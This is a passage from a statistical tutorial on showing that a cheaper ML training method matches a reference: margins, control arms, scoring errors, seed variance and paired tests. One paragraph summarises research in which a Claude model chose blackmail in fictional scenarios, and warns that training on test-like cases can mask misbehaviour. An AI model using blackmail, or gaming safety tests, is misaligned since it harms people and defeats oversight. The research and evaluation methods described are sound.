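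One possible cause is an under-tuned reference. Researchers may spend months adjusting their own method and then run the established one with its default settings. Suppose the reference scores only 68.0% as a result, and the cheaper method scores the same. The two models are equally accurate, but the cheaper method has gained only 4 of the 10 points that a well-tuned reference would have gained. Schumi and Wittes insist that a non-inferiority trial be a "fair fight", and they give the example of an unfair trial in which the comparison drug is given at too low a dose. Giving both methods the same tuning budget makes the comparison fairer, but it does not guarantee that the reference reaches its usual performance.

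A disappointing gain can also mean that the evaluation is insensitive. To find out which explanation is right, the laboratory can run the same evaluation on another group's published reference model and its baseline. If the published model shows its usual gain, the evaluation works and the laboratory's own reference needs more tuning.

Even a good result shows only that the evaluation can detect a difference as large as the reference's whole gain. The margin is much smaller, and the FDA defines assay sensitivity as the ability to detect a difference "of a specified size". The third check is therefore to add an arm that the laboratory has deliberately made worse by slightly more than the margin. For example, the laboratory could train the reference method on fewer comparisons or reverse some of the preference labels. It can't know in advance exactly how much this will lower the scores, so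 it helps to train several versions with increasing shares of reversed labels and see whether the scores fall steadily.

The test has to detect the loss in the degraded arm, so the interval for that arm's difference from the reference should lie wholly below zero. Failing the non-inferiority test is not enough, because in an experiment as small as the running example even an equally good method would usually fail. That experiment would detect a true loss of 5 points about 97% of the time but a loss of 2 points only about 34% of the time, so it is large enough to detect a bad method but too small to test non-inferiority at the chosen margin.

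Replacing a random fifth of the reference's answers with the baseline's simulates a model whose expected score is 2 points lower, without any training. This is a good way to find errors in the analysis code, but it overstates the sensitivity of the experiment. The simulated model gives the same answers as the reference to the other four fifths of the questions, so the standard error falls from 1.30 to 0.69 and the chance of detecting the loss rises to about 83%. A separately trained model would disagree with the reference far more often, which would make its loss harder to detect.

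*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* includes such a control, which the researchers called a negative equivalence control. They used the standard linear router to show that their measurements could have detected a real difference between routing designs. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, was 32.76, against 33.93 to 34.72 for their five equivalent designs. It beat the best of the five by just over the margin, and the difference was significant (p < 0.001).

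The linear router can serve as a check even though it was better than the other designs, because an arm with a known difference in either direction can show that the measurement works. A difference barely larger than the margin makes the test demanding. Three cruder routers, one of which assigns text to parts of the model by a fixed rule with no learning, did worse, with perplexities of 35.03 to 36.14. The researchers present these results as "graceful" degradation and as an extension of their finding. But all three routers are more than 1 point worse than the best design, and the equivalence margin is roughly 1 point, so they are more useful as degraded controls. Each had only one run, which limits how much they can show.

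The European Medicines Agency wants researchers to plan in the trial protocol how they will assess assay sensitivity. Without such a plan, an AI laboratory whose reference method fails to beat the baseline may keep changing the prompts or the scoring until it does. If a check fails, the comparison cannot show whether the two methods perform equally well, and the cheaper method may still be good.

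Trials of drugs for depression, anxiety and insomnia often fail to distinguish effective drugs from placebo, so the FDA warns that non-inferiority trials in these conditions may be uninformative. When it is doubtful in advance that a trial could detect a difference, the European draft recommends against a non-inferiority trial without a placebo group. If a placebo is not feasible, the only option may be to show that the new drug is better than the old one. The same caution applies to a benchmark on which the reference method only sometimes beats its baseline.

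### Ceilings and scoring errors

Scores near the maximum leave little room for a difference. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of that model, reports that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns to handle unfamiliar environments; and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI describes these results as the limit of what the tests can measure. Any two models that score between 98% and 100% on a test are within 2 points of each other, however much they differ on harder problems.

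A high reference score is not always a problem. If the baseline scores 60% and the reference 98%, the benchmark clearly separates them, but it may still fail to separate a good method from a very good one. Checking this requires a degraded arm that is nearly as good as the reference. A test can also be too hard, as the question-answering benchmarks were for the small models in the routing study.

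The obvious remedy is to use questions of moderate difficulty. Similarly, the European draft says that researchers trying to show that two drug treatments are equivalent may choose patients in whom a difference would be easier to detect. A laboratory has to choose the questions using separate data. If it keeps the questions that the reference answered correctly and the baseline got wrong, and then reuses those answers in the comparison, the reference will score 100% by construction and every other method will look worse than it is.

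Scoring errors can hide a difference even when the questions are good. Suppose the scoring program reverses a random share $e$ of its verdicts, marking right answers wrong and wrong answers right. A model with true accuracy $p$ then has an expected score of $p(1-e) + (1-p)e$, and the difference between two models becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (1 - 2e)\,\Delta$$

If 10% of verdicts are reversed, a true loss of 2.4 points appears as 1.9 points, which is within a 2-point margin. The reference's gain over the baseline also shrinks, from 10 points to 8, which the second check may reveal.

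Real errors can be much larger. Singh used two answer-extraction filters to score the same outputs from one uncompressed model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. These filters are rules for finding the final answer in the model's text. The score was 0.232 with one filter and 0.566 with the other. This was a small exploratory test of one model on one task, but the difference was larger than any effect of compression in Singh's study.

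If the stricter filter missed 59% of the correct answers that the other one found, and did so equally for every model, a true difference of 5 points would appear as about 2. But the filter may miss more correct answers from some models than from others. A training method that teaches the expected format will raise a model's score without making it better at mathematics, and this can create a difference or cancel a real one. Reading a sample of the rejected answers from each model takes an hour or two and usually shows whether the filter is rejecting correct answers.

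Flaws in published benchmarks are common enough to justify the effort. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that reviewers at the research organisation Epoch AI graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed. The reviewers did not have enough information to reach a verdict on another four.

### The models that imitated ChatGPT

In a well-known case, language models falsely appeared to match a stronger model because the evaluation measured the wrong thing. In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, at far lower cost than developing a comparable system. Some reported that their models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

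In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained imitation models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of imitation data, up to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words). About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The workers did not know which model had written each answer, and they could call a tie. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

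The researchers next tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training | 7-billion model | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation of ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| Imitation on similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation made the models less accurate. The larger baseline scored 11 points below ChatGPT, and the imitation model scored 16 points below. Broad imitation also did not raise scores on the other benchmarks, which covered general knowledge and programming.

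The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the baseline also used one 13% of the time, the model with the most imitation data did so 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, did so 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning technique in ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list and a summary, but the explanation was completely wrong.

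Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowd workers without expert knowledge or much time can easily miss such errors. More workers would not have helped, because averaging reduces random disagreement between judges but not mistakes they all make. GPT-4 did no better as a judge, since its ratings followed the same trends as the workers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

A baseline arm would probably not have exposed the problem either. The untreated models often failed to follow instructions, which any crowd worker would notice, so ChatGPT would have won easily and the evaluation would have seemed sensitive. It was sensitive to fluency and instruction following, but much less so to factual accuracy. A better control would have been ChatGPT's own answers with some of the facts changed and the style left alone. If the workers had rated those as highly as the originals, the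 ratings could not have supported a claim about accuracy. A degraded arm should therefore be worse in the way that the cheaper method is most likely to be worse.

### Choosing the outcomes for a parity claim

The imitation study implies that a laboratory should directly measure whatever it claims to have matched. If it claims to have matched factual accuracy, someone has to check the facts in the answers. Human preferences can support a claim that people like the answers equally well, which may be enough for some products.

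Combining many benchmarks in one index does not remove the need to choose an evaluation that could show a difference. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, graded by hand against the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, and none of the six models met the standard.

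An index can hide such differences when strengths and weaknesses cancel. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down the overall scores of two earlier models, 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A company that wanted a coding assistant would have chosen Claude Fable 5.1, despite its lower overall score.

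An index may also leave out the work that matters. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note that benchmarks tend to include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks. The paper's own tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects, require a model to gather context and use tools.

The weakness of hand-graded work is its small number of tasks. The October round had only 11, and if the November round was about as small, the 17-point gap is imprecise. The gap is still a good reason not to treat a tie on an index as evidence of equal performance in use. A laboratory should name the few outcomes that its users depend on and require the cheaper method to pass on each of them. It can also report the index, but a tie on the index supports only a claim about the index.

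Test results are also weaker evidence of general ability when the training data resemble the test. In a small example from the imitation study, training on about 6,000 synthetic examples similar to the test's factual questions raised the larger model's score from 20% to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. That is a real improvement on questions of this kind, but it is not a sign of general ability.

The same thing can happen with safety tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional scenarios in which an AI model can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, behaved badly in 22% of them. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well only lowered the rate to 15%. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with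 nearly three times as much data.

The researchers then tried a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This set had 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the largest set of scenarios, and it improved the test score just as much. But the model trained on the advice conversations did better on a separate automated audit of behaviour. Training on scenarios similar to the test had not reduced misbehaviour on the audit measures.

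The scenario test could separate good training data from poor, because the rate of bad behaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's principles. The test was uninformative only for comparisons with a model that had been trained on similar cases. A degraded version of the advice method would have passed the third check without revealing this limitation.

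Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. The danger to a parity claim is greatest when the cheaper method's data resemble the test and the reference's data do not, because the cheaper method gets an advantage that will not carry over to other situations. Before choosing the outcomes, a laboratory should compare both sets of training data with the test cases, and it should include at least one outcome that neither method has trained on. That outcome stops being useful for this purpose once developers train on similar cases, so a laboratory that uses an audit to improve its next model will need a different audit for its next parity claim.

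## How many training runs each method needs

The laboratory in the invented example trained one model with the reference method and one with the cheaper method, so the difference of -1.0 point and its standard error of 1.30 describe only those two models. They are enough to decide whether to release one model instead of the other. The claim that the cheaper *method* is as good as the reference is broader. It covers every model that people will train with the cheaper method, and two models trained the same way seldom score the same.

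A number called the random seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting values of new weights and the order of the examples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned one model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three versions scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

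With one run of each method, a laboratory cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the methods or from random variation between runs. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 693 runs of unchanged training code, that a competition testing each proposed improvement with a single seed would accept about one in seven useless changes.

### Variation between runs and between questions

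Knopov and Shvai split the variation in a run's score into two parts. Retraining changes the model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over all questions of the same kind. Call the variance of this part $\sigma^2$. The score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test, and this adds a variance $v$. If each method has $n$ runs and each run answers its own fresh sample of questions, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

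$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2(\sigma^2 + v)}{n}}$$

Adding questions reduces $v$ but leaves $\sigma^2$ as it was. Only more runs reduce the effect of both.

Suppose that in the invented example, retraining typically moves a model's true accuracy by 1.0 point. The standard error for a claim about the methods is then $\sqrt{1.30^2 + 2 \times 1.0^2} = 1.92$ points, rather than 1.30. With 100,000 questions instead of 1,000, the part due to the questions would fall from 1.30 to 0.13, but the total would still be 1.42. A 90% interval would extend 2.3 points either side of the estimate, so we could not rule out a loss of 2 points even if the two models tied exactly.

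The models from all the runs are usually tested on the same questions. If those questions happen to be hard, every run scores lower, and this shared effect cancels when the laboratory subtracts one method's average score from the other's. The laboratory therefore needs only the variance of the observed scores between runs, and adding a separate term for the questions would count some of that variance twice. In one of Knopov and Shvai's cases, a sentiment test called SST-2, this mistake would have raised the requirement from 5 runs per method to 20. The conclusion about the two methods applies only to the questions in the test. To extend it to other questions of the same kind, the laboratory needs to resample runs and questions together.

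### From a margin to a number of runs

The test itself is the TOST procedure from the first section, with one score per run as the data. The standard error comes from the spread of each method's own scores:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of runs. This is Welch's version of the t-test, which allows the two standard deviations to differ, as they often do between training methods. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five training procedures with three seeds each and measured the models' political agreement scores. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the procedure and the model.

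With few runs, the standard error is only a rough estimate, so the t distribution replaces the normal distribution. This raises the one-sided threshold from 1.645 to about 1.86 with five runs per method, and to at least 2.92 with two.

Knopov and Shvai then work out how many runs an equivalence test needs if the two methods are truly equal:

$$n \geq \frac{2(\sigma^2 + v)\left(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{(1+\pi)/2}\right)^2}{m^2}$$

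Here $n$ is the number of runs per method, and $m$ is the margin. The factor of 2 appears because both averages are uncertain. When all runs share a test, the observed variance between runs replaces $\sigma^2 + v$. The term $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the threshold for each one-sided test, 1.645 at the 5% level. The remaining term depends on the desired power, $\pi$. When the methods are equal, the test is equally likely to fail on either side of zero, so a power of 80% leaves a 10% chance of failure on each side. The corresponding value of $z$ is 1.28, and the square of the sum of the two $z$ values is 8.56.

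The number of runs each method needs rises with the square of the standard deviation and falls with the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples that number.

A non-inferiority test can fail on only one side, so at 80% power the second value is 0.84 instead of 1.28 and the squared sum is 6.18. Singh used 0.84 for an equivalence test, which needs 1.28. With the 2,730 mathematics problems mentioned in the first section, that test would have only about 60% power. It would need about 3,800 problems to reach 80%.

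For small experiments, Knopov and Shvai replace both $z$ values with the corresponding t values, using $2(n-1)$ degrees of freedom. Since the t values depend on $n$, the researcher increases $n$ until the inequality holds. In simulations with at least five runs per method and a predicted power of at least 20%, the predicted power was within 2.5 percentage points of the true power. With three runs it was off by up to 17 points, and with two runs it was close to zero in cases where the true power was as high as 18%. Knopov and Shvai therefore use at least five runs per method, even when the formula gives a smaller number.

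In the invented example, the number of runs needed depends heavily on the true difference between the methods. A standard error of 1.92 with one run of each method corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.36 points per run. With a 2-point margin, a non-inferiority test at the 5% level then needs seven runs of each method if they are truly equal. If the cheaper method is truly 1 point worse, it is only 1 point from the margin, and replacing $m$ with that distance gives 24 runs of each.

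### A comparison that two runs could not settle

The comparison of two training methods mentioned in the first section failed an equivalence test with only two runs per method. Knopov used the methods to train a type of image classifier. The score was AUROC for telling familiar from unfamiliar images, averaged over five test sets. The individual runs show why the test failed.

| Method | First run | Second run | Average |
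|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.6998 | 0.7047 | 0.7022 |
| Alternative | 0.7003 | 0.7155 | 0.7079 |

The averages differ by 0.0056, but the alternative method's two runs differ by 0.0152. The standard error is 0.0080. With a margin of 0.01, the lower test statistic is (0.0056 + 0.01)/0.0080 = 1.95 and the upper one is (0.0056 - 0.01)/0.0080 = -0.55. Welch's formula gives only 1.2 degrees of freedom, so the p-value is 0.33 and the 90% interval runs from -0.032 to +0.043.

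The methods had only about a 3% chance of passing. With two runs per method and a standard error of 0.0080, the interval would extend at least 0.023 either side of the estimate, so even identical averages would fail. The methods could pass only if the runs within each method happened to agree unusually well, which would narrow the interval.

The pooled variance of the four runs is 0.0000634, so for 80% power the formula gives 2 × 0.0000634 × 8.56/0.01² = 10.9, or 11 runs per method, and the small-sample correction raises this to 12. For 90% power, each method needs 15 runs. These counts apply if the methods are exactly equal. If the true difference is the observed 0.0056, 12 runs per method give only 36% power, and 80% power requires about 42. With a margin of 0.005 instead of 0.01, even exactly equal methods would need 45 runs each for 80% power.

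All of these counts depend on an extremely uncertain estimate of the variance, based on two runs of each method. If the scores are normally distributed and both methods are equally variable, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.004 to 0.05. Each method would need four runs at the lower end, which the rule would raise to five, and about 430 at the upper end. Knopov and Shvai therefore describe their figure of 12 as an order of magnitude. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had the same problem with their three Greek runs, which gave an estimated standard deviation of 4.4 points with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

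Few runs can still be enough when the scores hardly vary. *QLPO* (2026) compares GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, with a new method that trains models to give shorter answers. Over three runs each, the new method averaged 69.0% (standard deviation 0.4) and GRPO averaged 68.7% (standard deviation 0.5). Welch's method gives a 90% interval of about -0.5 to +1.1 points for the difference. If the researchers had fixed a non-inferiority margin of 1 point beforehand, the new method would have passed. The minimum of five runs applies to planning with the formula. The test keeps its intended error rate with fewer runs, provided the scores are roughly normal.

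### Checks on real models

Real scores are often not normally distributed, so Knopov and Shvai tested the formula on two public collections of trained models. One contains 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their random seed, all trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The other, MultiBERTs, contains 25 separately pretrained copies of the language model BERT, each fine-tuned on several tasks. The table gives the number of runs each method needs for 80% power with a margin of 1 point, if the methods are truly equal.

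| Test | Test items | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 10,000 | 1.36 points | 33 |
| RTE (whether one sentence implies another) | 277 | 6.09 points | 636 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 872 | 0.49 points | 5 |
| MNLI (implication, larger test) | 9,815 | 0.21 points | 3, raised to 5 |

The three language tasks used the same models and training recipe, but one needs over a hundred times as many runs as another. Fine-tuning on RTE is unstable, so even a margin of 5 points would take 27 runs per method, and no realistic budget could establish parity within 1 point. A standard deviation measured on one benchmark is therefore a poor basis for planning runs on another.

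Knopov and Shvai had 1,000 classifiers, so they could measure the power directly by repeatedly drawing two groups at random and testing them for equivalence. At a margin of 1.73 points, the formula gives 12 runs and a predicted power of 83%. The measured power was 79%. When they shifted one group's scores by exactly the margin, the test wrongly showed equivalence at most 5.5% of the time. These results are reassuring because the scores were far from normally distributed. Most were close together, but a tenth of the classifiers scored at least 2 points below the median, and the worst scored 8 points below.

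They also compared pairs of training choices, with ten runs per method. Two optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a network's weights) gave equivalent accuracy within 1 point, and so did two activation functions. With only two of the ten runs per method, the same comparisons would have established equivalence just 2 to 4% of the time, and with five runs, 7 to 9% of the time.

### Estimating the variance with a pilot

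A lab that doesn't know its variance can estimate it from a few pilot runs of each method and put the estimate into the formula. Knopov and Shvai suggest four to six pilot runs per method. They tested the full procedure on the CIFAR-10 classifiers, with five pilot runs per method and then a new experiment of the size the formula gave. The target power was 80%, but the procedure established equivalence only 66% of the time at a margin of 1.73 points and 60% at 1 point.

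About two thirds of the pilots led to an experiment that was too small. Variance estimates fall below the true value more often than above it, because a few large overestimates balance many small underestimates. Pilots also tend to miss rare bad runs. A pilot of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds.

It is better to plan with an upper confidence limit for the variance than with the estimate itself. With five runs of each method, the upper 80% limit is 1.74 times the estimated variance. Using this limit raised the success rates to 80% and 78%. At the 1-point margin, it also raised the average number of runs for both methods together, including the pilot, from 77 to 121. In the invented example, if a pilot of that size gave the standard deviation of 1.36 points, two equal methods would need 11 runs each instead of seven.

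The simplest course is to leave the pilot runs out of the final test. Including them makes the number of runs depend on some of the scores being tested, so the test's usual error rate may no longer hold.

### Reversing a ranking by changing the calibration sample

A method can depend on chance even when it involves no training in the usual sense. GPTQ and AWQ, the two 4-bit compression methods from the first section, both use a small calibration sample of text to decide how to round the weights. To compare them, Singh drew five samples from the same collection of web text, each with 128 passages of 2,048 tokens. Both methods received the same passages in the same order each time, so neither had an advantage from better text.

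The table shows the results for four models on two benchmarks, in percentage points. The gap is the difference between the methods' average scores over the five samples, and each range is the difference between a method's best and worst scores.

| Model | Benchmark | Gap | GPTQ range | AWQ range | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 1.2 | 4.1 | 1.8 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 9.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | no |
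| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 3.1 | 6.4 | 2.9 | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 1.8 | 1.1 | 3.4 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.5 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | yes |

In five of the eight cases, GPTQ was better with one sample and AWQ with another. In seven, at least one method's results varied by as much as the gap between the two methods' averages. A researcher who used a single sample could have reported either method as the winner, or a tie.

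The evidence is stronger for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. On MMLU, the larger of the two methods' standard deviations between samples was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error due to the questions. On GSM8K, with 1,000 problems, that standard deviation was about the same size as the standard error, so some of the reversals there may be due to which problems were in the test.

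Averaging over five samples helped. When Singh resampled the calibration draws and the questions together, the order of the averages reversed less than 5% of the time in six of the eight cases. Singh does not conclude that five samples are enough in general, because we can learn little about rarer results by resampling only five values.

### What counts as a run

Each run should repeat every random stage that people will repeat when they use the method. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, that means training a new reward model as well as repeating the final reinforcement learning. If all the runs share one reward model that happens to be good, their results will be similar and will understate how much the method can vary. Ideally, each run would also use newly collected preference judgements, but these are expensive. A cheaper approximation is to use a different subset of the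 existing judgements for each run.

Often the runs repeat only the last stage of training. *WinDOM* (2026) reports three runs of a model that learns to find items on a computer screen. The seed changed the selection of 8,000 training prompts, their order and the answers that the model sampled during training, but all three runs began from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Their accuracy varied by only 0.4 to 0.9 points on three tests. This is good evidence that the last stage is stable, but it doesn't show how much the results would have varied if the earlier stage had been repeated too. In the MultiBERTs collection, pretraining accounted for an estimated 38% of the variance between runs on two tasks and 13% on the third, and fine-tuning accounted for the rest, so repeating only one of the two stages would have missed part of the variation.

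If both methods start from the same pretrained model, a laboratory can reasonably keep that model fixed and say so. The claim is then that the methods do equally well on that model.

Repeating a run with the same seed does not count as a new run either. In *LODESTAR* (2026), which trains a system to choose between candidate answers, a same-seed repeat changed the score by only 0.0010, because large computations on graphics processors are not perfectly reproducible. Using different seeds for the training data gave a standard deviation of 0.0054.

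Asking one trained model the same questions several times measures even less. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested whether encouraging models to reason longer improved their accuracy on puzzles. It evaluated each model three times with each prompt and applied TOST to the three scores, with a margin of 5 points. The models gave their most probable answer each time, so the nominal seeds had no effect, and the runs differed only through small irregularities in servers and processors. Scores differed between prompts by about 1 point or less, and the prompts counted as equivalent.

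That question required no retraining because it concerned prompts for existing models. But three repeats on the same puzzles measure only server variation, and different puzzles might have given another result. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the runs "are not independent samples" and call the equivalence result suggestive. They recommend comparing the answers puzzle by puzzle, which would have used 5,000 observations instead of three. Applying the same three-repeat test to one model from each of two training methods would still provide only one training run per method.

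Some researchers run both methods on the same list of seeds and analyse the difference within each pair. Pairing can help a great deal when the seed controls something that affects both methods alike, such as the order of the data. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a new reinforcement learning method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on three shared seeds with a small model. The standard error of the average gain is 0.10 points when the runs are analysed as pairs, but 0.44 when they are treated as independent. On the CIFAR-10 classifiers, however, scores from the same seed were, if anything, negatively correlated, and planning with pairs would have required more runs. The laboratory should choose between the two analyses beforehand, because picking the narrower interval afterwards biases the result towards parity.

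### Failed runs

Researchers sometimes drop runs in which training collapsed and report only the rest, which can hide the main weakness of a cheaper method. Suppose the method matches the reference in nine runs out of ten but collapses in the tenth and scores 20 points lower. It then scores 2 points lower on average, which equals the margin, so a sound test should pass it at most 5% of the time. If the researchers leave out the collapsed runs, the method will look as good as the reference however many runs they do.

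An experiment can miss collapses even if it keeps every run. If 10% of runs collapse, a five-run experiment has a 59% chance of containing no collapse, and nearly all such experiments will pass if their scores vary little. Knopov and Shvai warn about this case and recommend treating the failure rate as a separate outcome. Estimating that rate takes many runs. After five runs with no failure, its 95% upper limit is still 45%, and bringing the limit below 10% takes 29 runs with no failure.

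The rule for deciding which runs have failed must not depend on the final score. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) counts a run as diverged if its training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, stays more than 0.5 nats per token above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps. Of four runs that differed only in their seed, two diverged. In a third, the loss rose sharply but soon recovered, so the run counted as stable. For each setting, the paper reports the share of 20 runs that diverged.

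In practice, a laboratory would notice a diverged run and restart it. Restarting can count as part of the method if the laboratory applies the same rule to both methods, reports how many runs of each diverged, and includes the wasted computing time in each method's total. A method that needs half the computing time per run but fails half the time saves nothing. The low Greek score is a harder case. In that run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other runs. If users would receive such a model, the run belongs in the average.

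### Checkpoints and tuning

A training run produces many checkpoints, and picking the one with the highest test score inflates the result. If the scores of ten late checkpoints varied independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would be about 1.5 points above their average by chance. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the real advantage is usually smaller, but it can still be large relative to a 2-point margin. A cheaper method could therefore appear as good as the reference because its developers used its best checkpoint but the reference's last one.

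Both methods need the same rule for choosing checkpoints, fixed in advance. The runs in *LODESTAR* always end at the last step of a fixed budget. The image-classifier study took each run's checkpoint about ten epochs (passes through the training data) before training diverged. A laboratory can also choose checkpoints by their score on separate questions. Picking the best of several seeds also inflates the score. *LODESTAR* avoided this by using the median of its three runs for its detailed tests.

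Both methods also need equal tuning, for the reason given in the previous section. *The Illusion of Diversity* includes a simplified version of its new method as a control and gives both the same tuning budget. When one method uses much less compute, equal tuning could mean trying the same number of settings or using the same total compute. Under the second definition, a method that needs a tenth of the compute per run would get ten times as many trials. An equal number of settings is safer for a claim about performance, while equal compute is relevant to someone deciding how to use a compute budget. Either way, the final comparison needs new runs with the chosen settings, because the best score in the tuning search was probably due in part to luck.

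### When a laboratory can train a large model only once

Many laboratories cannot afford to train their largest model five times with each method. One run of each gives no information about the variation between runs, so a claim about the methods needs an estimate of that variation from elsewhere. With the invented 2-point margin, an exact tie would show non-inferiority only if the standard deviation between runs were below 0.86 points. With the observed loss of 1.0 point, the standard deviation would have to be below 0.43 points. These limits ignore the variation due to questions, so the true limits are lower.

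One possible source is the last few checkpoints of a single training run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained ten models of about 1 billion parameters with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. They found that the variation between a run's last checkpoints correlated strongly with the variation between starting weights ($R^2$ = 0.82) and between data orders ($R^2$ = 0.86). Scoring these checkpoints takes almost no extra compute and is a good way to find benchmarks that are too noisy for a fine comparison. But a strong correlation doesn't mean that the variation between checkpoints is the same size as the variation between runs, and you can't tell from a single successful run how often others would fail.

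Repeating the whole comparison on a smaller model is more informative. The laboratory can train ten small models with each method, test for non-inferiority, and then check that the difference between the single pair of large models is consistent with the result. This supports a claim about the methods at the smaller scale. Extending the claim to the large model requires assuming that neither the difference between methods nor the variation between runs grows with model size. Results at two or three smaller sizes would make that assumption more plausible.

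A laboratory comparing alignment methods can often save money by pretraining the large model once and repeating only the preference training, because pretraining usually costs far more. If even that is too expensive, it can carefully compare one finished model from each method and report that this particular model, trained with the cheaper method, does as well as the other.

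## Testing two models on the same benchmark items

Two trained models normally answer the same benchmark questions, so a laboratory can compare their answers question by question. This paired comparison is much more precise than comparing two separate scores, and the standard error of 1.30 points in the invented example assumes it. The result applies only to those two models, and a claim about the training methods also requires repeated training runs.

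### The paired standard error

In the example, the 1,000 questions divide as follows.

| | Cheaper method right | Cheaper method wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 650 | 90 | 740 |
| Reference wrong | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

The models disagree on 170 questions, which is a discordance rate of 17%. Give each question the value -1 if only the reference is right, +1 if only the cheaper method is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these values is the difference in accuracy, $d$ = (80 - 90)/1,000 = -0.01, or -1.0 point. The squared value is 1 where the models disagree and 0 everywhere else, so its average is the discordance rate, $p_d$. Variance is the average square minus the square of the average. Dividing by the number of questions, $n$, and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference:

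$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_d - d^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.17 - 0.0001}{1000}} = 0.0130$$

The formula for two independent scores gives a much larger figure:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26 + 0.73 \times 0.27}{1000}} = 0.0197$$

The formula for independent samples would be correct if each model had answered its own 1,000 questions. Two unrelated models with these scores would disagree on 39% of questions. The models in the example disagree on 17%, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Using the independent-samples formula here widens the 90% interval from (-3.1, +1.1) to (-4.2, +2.2), and the laboratory would need 2.3 times as many questions to recover the lost precision.

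A paired analysis requires knowing which answers belong to the same question. Guo and colleagues compared prompts using three scores per prompt. They kept the result for every puzzle but did not link the results across prompts, so they could not run a paired test afterwards. Saving a question identifier with every answer avoids this problem.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is false when several concern the same passage or document. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for this case, intended for candidate models that are cheaper or simpler than the reference. The test counts both models' right and wrong answers within each group of related questions and treats each group as one unit of analysis. If the 1,000 questions came in groups of five, and the values of -1, 0 and +1 had a correlation of 0.1 within a group, the variance would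 be 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 times as large. The standard error would rise from 1.30 to 1.54 points.

### McNemar's test

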